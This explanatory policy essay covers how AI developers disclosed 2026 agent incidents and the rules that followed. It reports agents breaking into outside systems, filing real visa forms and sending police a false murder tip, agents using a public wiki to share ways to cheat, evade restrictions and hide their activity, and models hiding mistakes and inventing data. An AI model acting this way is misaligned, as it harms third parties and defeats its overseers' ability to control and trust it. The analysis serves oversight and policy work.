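Anthropic's growth can't show that candour was profitable either. Kahn attributes the growth partly to strong demand for the company's coding tools. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's focus on safety helped it win large customers, because the same work made its models more reliable and controllable. Those customers may have been paying for reliability, which they would have wanted just as much if Anthropic had never published the blackmail result.

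The political harm is also hard to attribute to the system card. A company that wants government contracts presumably does not want a White House adviser to accuse it of fear-mongering. But Sacks objected to Anthropic's lobbying and its general warnings about AI, so he might have made the same accusation even if Anthropic had not published the system card.

No experiment seems to have tested how customers or the public judge an AI developer that discloses a failure. The closest survey is probably *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which measured people's trust in AI companies and whether they thought developers put safety ahead of profits. It didn't measure how that trust would change after a company reported a bad result.

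An experiment could test this fairly easily. Researchers could randomly assign people to read that a developer had found a fault in its own model, that a journalist had found it, or nothing about any fault, and then ask which model they would buy. They could also vary whether the headline mentioned a simulation. Including people who buy software for companies would make the results more informative, since much of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses.

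### When a bad report is worse than none

Suppose a company has found something alarming in a test. Publishing it costs *P* in bad publicity. Staying silent costs *S* in suspicion, and there is a probability *q* that the result comes out anyway, at a further cost of *L*. A company that cares only about its reputation will publish if:

*P* < *S* + *q* × *L*

With invented values of 10 for *P*, 2 for *S* and 30 for *L*, the company publishes only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 27%. If critics become harsher towards companies that report problems and *P* rises to 20, the threshold rises to 60%. If they instead become harsher towards silence and *S* rises to 8, the threshold falls to 7%.

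The chance of exposure depends on what the company is hiding. Outsiders can test a released model, as Anthropic did with its competitors' models, but they have almost no chance of discovering on their own what an early version did before release. A company could therefore probably have hidden Apollo's warning about Opus 4.

Companies worry about this kind of damage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and what companies disclose about AI risks, includes a 2018 filing in which Microsoft warned investors that flawed or controversial AI could cause "brand or reputational harm". If scrutiny falls mainly on companies that report problems, companies will learn to keep quiet.

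One proposal from an AI safety forum is that a poor system card should never draw more hostility than no card. Critics would still point out the card's mistakes, but they would also name the companies that had disclosed nothing on the subject. For example, someone who criticised Anthropic for losing a dataset would add that its competitors hadn't said whether they had ever lost one.

This would be fairer to candid companies and require only some restraint from critics. It might also encourage companies to publish an almost empty system card and claim credit for it. Critics could avoid that by giving an almost empty card only slightly more credit than no card, and giving much more to one that reports real problems. Headlines are harder to fix, because journalists can write about a published blackmail result but usually can't write about a test that a company kept private.

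### Safety research that stays inside the company

Companies can also withhold research on how to make models safer. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that draws on conversations with current and former staff, calls this "safety hoarding" when the motive is commercial. A company might want to be the only one with a safe product, or to comply with a future law before its competitors can. It might expect criticism if people knew it had found a technique that works but costs too much to use. It might be reluctant to publish a problem it can't yet solve.

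The essay is confident that leading developers keep some safety research internal, but much less confident about why. The evidence on motives is anecdotal and mixed:

- At OpenAI, Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of the safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company publishes most of its work on existential risk. Steven Adler, who had left, recalled pushback against publishing research that drew attention to such risks.
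- Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to a Financial Times report.
- An Anthropic researcher described staff as "generally very free to publish", although teams weigh the benefit against the effort.

Many of the reasons developers don't publish everything are probably innocent. Writing a good paper takes time, and some safety research would help people attack models or build more capable ones. Publication can even cause the behaviour that researchers are studying. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because its training data included transcripts that Anthropic had published from an earlier experiment on deception. Anthropic largely fixed the problem. Developers can filter such material out of their training data, so this risk is a better argument for careful publication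 than for secrecy.

The self-driving car industry offers stronger evidence of commercial hoarding. The essay cites a 2025 interview study by Sandhaus and colleagues, which found that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. AI developers might feel the same way, especially if large customers choose a model for its reliability. If so, demand for safer models could make companies work harder on safety while sharing less of what they learn.

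### What a company can gain by being candid

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) predicts that companies with a better reputation for safety will attract the best staff and the most customers more easily. A reputation for honesty also gives people more reason to believe a company's good results. If a developer has reported no problems in five system cards, a clean sixth one isn't very informative. Anthropic's reports of good behaviour are more credible because it has also published bad results.

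Amodei made a related argument in August 2026, when an investor blamed him for turning the public against AI. According to Kahn, he replied that the industry had "a crisis of trust" and couldn't solve it with "a glitzy marketing campaign". He thought companies would have to deliver the benefits they had promised.

But a company can also earn this trust by disclosing what suits it and keeping quiet about the rest. In a February 2026 interview carried by Texas Public Radio, the host described Anthropic as "one of the most secretive" AI firms, although it has a better reputation than most for openness about safety. Anthropic also treated as proprietary many of the answers sought for the Transparency Index. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving investors and staff the impression that the company wouldn't push the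 frontier of AI capabilities, then pushing it without clearly acknowledging the change.

Publishing the blackmail result may have been convenient for Anthropic, because it made Opus 4 look impressively capable as well as dangerous and supported laws that the company wanted. Anthropic's disclosure of the missing dataset and Apollo's advice is better evidence of honesty, because it made the company look careless and had little marketing value.

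Readers still can't tell what the company left out. A fixed list of questions from a regulator or an independent body would make selective disclosure harder, because unanswered questions would be visible. It would also make comparisons between developers fairer, since each would have to say whether it had tested for blackmail and what it had found.

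## The AI agent incidents of 2026: who disclosed, when and under what pressure

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. A developer can usually keep a bad test result private, but it has less control when an agent gets into someone else's computer systems, because the victim may notice or a stranger may find the traces. Several such cases became public in 2026, mostly involving models that developers were training or testing. They became public in different ways, so they give some evidence about which pressures lead developers to disclose.

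### Who knew what, and when

| Incident | Date of event | Developer knew | Victim told | Public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Noticed it itself | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | By 30 July | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | From May | Weeks before the public | – | 4 September | Researchers and Reuters |
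| OpenAI agents attack the RubyGems software repository | From 11 May | Unclear | Apparently not before 11 September | Attack on 12 May, OpenAI's role on 11 September | RubyGems, then researchers |
| Six further cases at OpenAI | From October 2025 | May to August for at least five | – | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Incident at Google | – | – | – | September | Press |
| Claude model files 20 US visa applications | May and August | Late September | By 9 October | By 9 October | Anthropic and the press |
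| Claude model sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Police and Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | By 13 October | – |

The Australian government heard about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened, in an email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Philadelphia police heard about the false tip after 81 days, based on the dates in *ИИ Anthropic решил помочь следствию и отправил полиции фальшивую наводку*, an article on the Russian technology site The Geek.

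Anthropic was unaware of the tip for 72 of those days and took another nine to tell the police. OpenAI found the Medicare breach sometime in August, so it took 44 to 74 days to notice and another 10 to 40 to tell the government. Both companies were unaware for more than half of the delay.

Neither incident seems to have done much damage. The fake tip went into a spam folder, and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the effect on privacy as minor, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Both victims still objected to the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports the American criticism, and Albanese told OpenAI's Sam Altman of his country's "extreme concern".

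### Incidents the developers had missed

Developers had missed many of these incidents, so they could not disclose them. Buie-Moltz describes in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected and stopped the July attack by itself. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

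OpenAI then searched its old records for similar cases and found the Medicare breach. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said the review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI selecting material for people to examine. Anthropic also found its first three incidents by reviewing old test transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* later put the total at four, or about one for every 120 million transcripts.

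The number of incidents a company reports is a poor measure of how safe its models are, because it also depends on how thoroughly the company searches. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported the most, but they have also searched hard, and a competitor that has reported nothing may not have looked. Ranking developers by reported incidents would therefore penalize those that keep the best records.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a company missed an incident or hid it. In May, agents flooded RubyGems, a service that distributes code to programmers, with malicious packages. The nonprofit Nightingale Collective traced the attack to OpenAI in September and said that, as far as it knew, the company had never told RubyGems. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, points out that if this is true, both possible explanations are bad. Either OpenAI still couldn't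 find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems.

OpenAI might also have been partway through its search, which was still going on in October. After the report, it confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems but said their tasks were benign and the information they retrieved was public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. That statement doesn't establish when the company found out, and only someone with access to its internal records could determine that.

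### A victim that could speak

Hugging Face's announcement, three days after the attack ended, was probably the most productive disclosure of the year. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, one day after realising its agents were involved. It might have come forward anyway, but staying silent would have been risky while the victim was investigating. The incident also prompted the review that uncovered the Medicare breach. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, the Australian government might not have heard about its own breach until much later.

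RubyGems disclosed its incident even faster, but with much less effect. A member of its security team announced a major attack on 12 May, the day after it began, but didn't know who was responsible. The Nightingale Collective named OpenAI 122 days later, based on clues such as packages with "oai" in their names and similarities to the agents that had used the German wiki.

The wiki was a dormant site for programmers, so probably no one was watching for intruders. A victim can pressure a developer only if it notices the incident and can tell whose agent was responsible. A large technology company is more likely to do both than a volunteer project, which may need more help.

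### Journalists and outside researchers

The German wiki is the clearest case in which outside scrutiny changed what a developer disclosed. In late August, Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents on the wiki, according to NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carries the original Reuters story. The agents had used the site as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and disguise their activity.

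According to Reuters, OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks. The day after the story appeared, OpenAI confirmed it and said that its disclosure practices "need to expand" (quoted in LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*). Eleven days later, the company published a new disclosure process.

OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the wiki activity because the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. This explanation makes some sense if disclosure is meant to warn people who might have been harmed, since damage to an abandoned wiki would affect few people. It is much weaker if disclosure is meant to show how models behave. Agents that teach each other to avoid oversight are a safety concern wherever they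 do it, and a second example makes it harder to dismiss the first as a fluke.

Reuters also reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

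Google likewise confirmed an incident in September only after a press report. Journalists seem effective at getting a company to confirm what it already knows, but they depend on a source or on traces that somebody can find. The wiki happened to be public. If the agents had used a private server, they might have left nothing for Von Arx and Slade Byrd to discover.

### A rival's disclosure

Anthropic published its first three incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's post about Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure near the beginning and encourages other AI companies to carry out similar reviews. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement influenced Anthropic's, though Anthropic may have had its own reasons to check.

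A rival's disclosure can help a company work out what to search for, and can make confessing less embarrassing because the company is no longer the only one with a problem. Anthropic also had a fairly sympathetic explanation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company had told Claude the test was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

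Government testers, like rivals, can put pressure on a developer to disclose. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. At the end of the month, Anthropic discussed that incident along with its own three in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic could hardly have kept the incident in the institute's test quiet, because the institute had run the test and had its own account.

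Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express. Disclosure therefore seems to spread between competitors, but this depends on one company going first, and OpenAI did so in July only after its victim had spoken out.

### Governments and parliaments

Governments have been better at getting promises about future incidents than at uncovering past ones. Australia's government didn't know about the Medicare breach until OpenAI told it, but it could then apply far more pressure than a volunteer project could. Lehane admitted that OpenAI "should have been a lot faster", and the company began working with the government on recommendations for reporting. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they supported mandatory reporting, according to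 the Romanian article *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*.

On 13 October, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share incident details immediately. Two days later, OpenAI promised to alert affected organisations there as soon as it was confident an incident had occurred. It gave no deadline, and Lehane said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

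The word "confident" gives OpenAI wide discretion over when to disclose. The company could be suspicious on Monday, fairly sure by Friday and confident three weeks later, and still keep its promise. Lehane reasonably explained that timing is difficult because some governments want a thorough analysis before they hear anything, while others want to know at once. A short initial warning followed by a full report would satisfy both.

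### OpenAI's new disclosure process

On 16 September, OpenAI published six more incidents and a procedure for reporting future ones. It promised to disclose incidents more systematically, which amounts to admitting that its earlier reporting was not systematic enough. The company had previously waited until it had several cases to publish together, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

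*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes what the models did. An unreleased model added instructions to its own summaries of its work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Models in training for GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Another model looked for leaked passwords to online services and made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. In the remaining cases, models uploaded files to public websites without asking or passed messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate.

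Outsiders probably couldn't have discovered most of what the six reports describe, because the evidence was in OpenAI's training records. The reports are therefore better evidence of candour than the confirmation of the wiki incident, although OpenAI published them under heavy criticism. The company warned that they were not a complete account and didn't show how often such behaviour occurs.

Under the new process, any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams decide what to do with it:

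| Track | Target for public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed target |

These targets would be a large improvement. OpenAI published the most recent of the six cases 38 days after discovering it on 9 August, while at least three others went unpublished for 114 days. An employee who is overruled after calling for an incident to be disclosed can appeal to senior leadership.

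Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that a case now counts as an incident even if it caused no harm and doesn't fit a wider pattern. This may be the most useful change, because outsiders can learn from a model that hides its mistakes in training before a more capable model does the same thing to a customer.

The process is weakest for incidents like the Medicare breach. Cases that involve third parties generally go on the slowest track, even though someone outside the company may need to change a password or check for missing data. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but that legal and security obligations can delay the details. It could tell the victim within a day or two and take longer over the public report.

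The same company also decides which track a case belongs on. The target of six business days starts only when staff agree that a case is ready for disclosure, so it does little to help if they take a month to agree. Kai Chen, who leads OpenAI's alignment research, said the company acted voluntarily because the industry had no shared disclosure standard. OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, which would reduce this problem.

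### New rules since October

The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which oversees AI development and safety, responded to Anthropic's October disclosures within hours. It announced that companies must notify affected parties and deal with incidents involving their models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the announcement came on the day Anthropic briefed the force.

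According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the force then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents to federal officials. Three federal agencies later published voluntary practices for training and testing advanced agents. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's restrictions or oversight. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company.

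This definition fits the 2026 cases better than older rules do. In the case of the visa applications, for example, Anthropic had told a model to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it, which was not a cyberattack. The federal practices also cover near misses, events that could easily have become incidents.

Existing duties to report serious incidents have gaps. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials decided the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the break-in was reportable under European law but that future incidents may not be. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure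 framework within weeks* reports that the wiki incident doesn't fit neatly into either of the EU code's categories, security breaches and serious harm.

From 1 January 2027, New York will require large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that the period begins when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that reasonably suggest one. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

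In November, Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the Medicare breach. It plans to set up an AI safety regulator and will consider requiring companies to report incidents within a fixed time. It will also consider making it a crime for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. These are mostly plans, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

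### What companies tell investors

US securities law generally requires listed companies to tell investors about risks and other information only if they are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. Company filings may therefore leave out AI incidents that don't meet this standard.

Suppose a company with $200 billion in annual revenue runs a chatbot that gives someone dangerous medical advice, and the company settles for $2 million, or 0.001% of its revenue. The settlement may be very important to the patient's family, but few investors would change their minds about the shares because of it. Many AI incidents are probably immaterial in this sense.

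Investors may still also put pressure on AI developers. Anthropic filed for a planned stock market listing in October, and a listed company that hides a serious incident from its investors could face expensive lawsuits. But investors mostly need to know what could affect the company's value. The Philadelphia tip and most near misses probably wouldn't qualify, so securities law can't replace a reporting system designed for safety.

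### Whether penalties encourage concealment

Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business thinks policymakers should above all encourage rapid disclosure. Buie-Moltz quotes his concern that companies might hide problems if reporting them automatically led to punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. Hoefer adds that a candid report could help prevent the next incident but could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

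A simple calculation shows that the concern is legitimate. Suppose an incident will cost a company *F* in fines and damages if it becomes known, and there is a probability *d* that it will become known even if the company says nothing. A company that reports the incident pays *F*, while one that stays silent pays *d* × *F* on average, which is less unless exposure is certain.

A government can change this by being lenient towards companies that report. If they pay only a share *r* of the normal cost, reporting is cheaper whenever *r* is less than *d*. Alternatively, it can add a penalty *G* for concealment. Reporting is then cheaper if:

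*F* < *d* × (*F* + *G*), and therefore *G* > *F* × (1 − *d*) ÷ *d*

| Chance of exposure | Most that a company reporting itself can pay | Or smallest extra penalty for hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% of *F* | 3 × *F* |
| 50% | 50% of *F* | 1 × *F* |
| 80% | 80% of *F* | 0.25 × *F* |

Laseter's concern is therefore an argument against punishing reported and hidden incidents equally. It is a much weaker argument against a legal duty to report, provided that the penalty for hiding is large enough. New York's maximum fine of $3 million looks too small to persuade a company on its own. If an incident would cost a company $100 million in lawsuits and has a 50% chance of exposure, the extra penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $100 million to make reporting cheaper. A company that cares about its reputation has other reasons to report.

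The objection to Laseter is that voluntary reporting leaves the public dependent on the companies, as happened in 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki and RubyGems incidents only after others had published them, and it alone decided how long Australia could wait. Laseter's colleague Chris Parker suggests a compromise based on product recalls, where companies often know about defects that customers can't see. Such systems need incentives for companies to come forward and credible consequences for those that don't.

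### Protection for companies that report

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports a problem promptly and honestly. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours. The calculation suggests they could work well for incidents that are unlikely to be exposed, such as a model hiding its mistakes in training, because penalties would have to be very large to have the same effect.

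Exempting developers from all liability for incidents they report would be hard to defend. If an agent destroys a small company's data, the company shouldn't lose its claim to compensation because the developer reported the incident on time. The exemption would also weaken the developer's reason to prevent incidents. A narrower rule could reduce fines or prevent lawyers from using the report itself as evidence, while still allowing victims to sue using other evidence. For near misses, which have no victims, a government could offer much broader protection.

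### Deadlines and the time before discovery

A mandatory deadline mainly shortens the period after a company finds out. If a 72-hour rule had applied to the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic would have had to tell the police six days sooner, cutting the total delay from 81 days to 75. The Australian government would have heard 7 to 37 days sooner. Earlier notice would be worth having, especially when a victim's data is exposed, but the incidents would have taken just as long to discover.

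A deadline that starts at discovery can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, since a company that never searches its old transcripts never starts the 72 hours. New York partly addresses this by counting from when a company knows facts that reasonably suggest an incident, but a company that keeps poor records may not have those facts either. GovAI therefore recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, and the federal practices call for logs that are hard to alter. A duty to monitor agents during training and testing would help more directly, because developers found many of these incidents only in later reviews.

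GovAI also wants reporting duties to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. That would bring in most of the 2026 cases. It might also produce very many reports, particularly if every agent that tries a forbidden website counts as a near miss, and a small regulator could easily overlook an important report among many trivial ones. A sensible system might combine quick individual reports on serious cases with a quarterly summary of the rest.

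### Outside investigators

An outside investigation can answer questions that a company's own report leaves open, such as whether OpenAI knew about RubyGems before September. OpenAI let outside groups, including METR and Redwood Research, study the Hugging Face break-in. GovAI credits the voluntary investigations with concrete lessons about building safer systems but notes that their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

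GovAI proposes compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which the EU's rules don't currently require. Developers would also have to plan how to fix the failures, have someone check that they did, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Giving investigators a legal right to see logs and interview staff would make hidden incidents more likely to come out, so a government could rely less on very large fines or very generous leniency.

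Such investigators would need security clearance for sensitive systems and enough technical skill to search records as large as OpenAI's 50 petabytes. Few people outside the companies have that skill, and some who do may hope to work for the companies later. Even with full access, investigators could have trouble explaining an agent's behaviour, particularly if the agent wrote down little of its reasoning.
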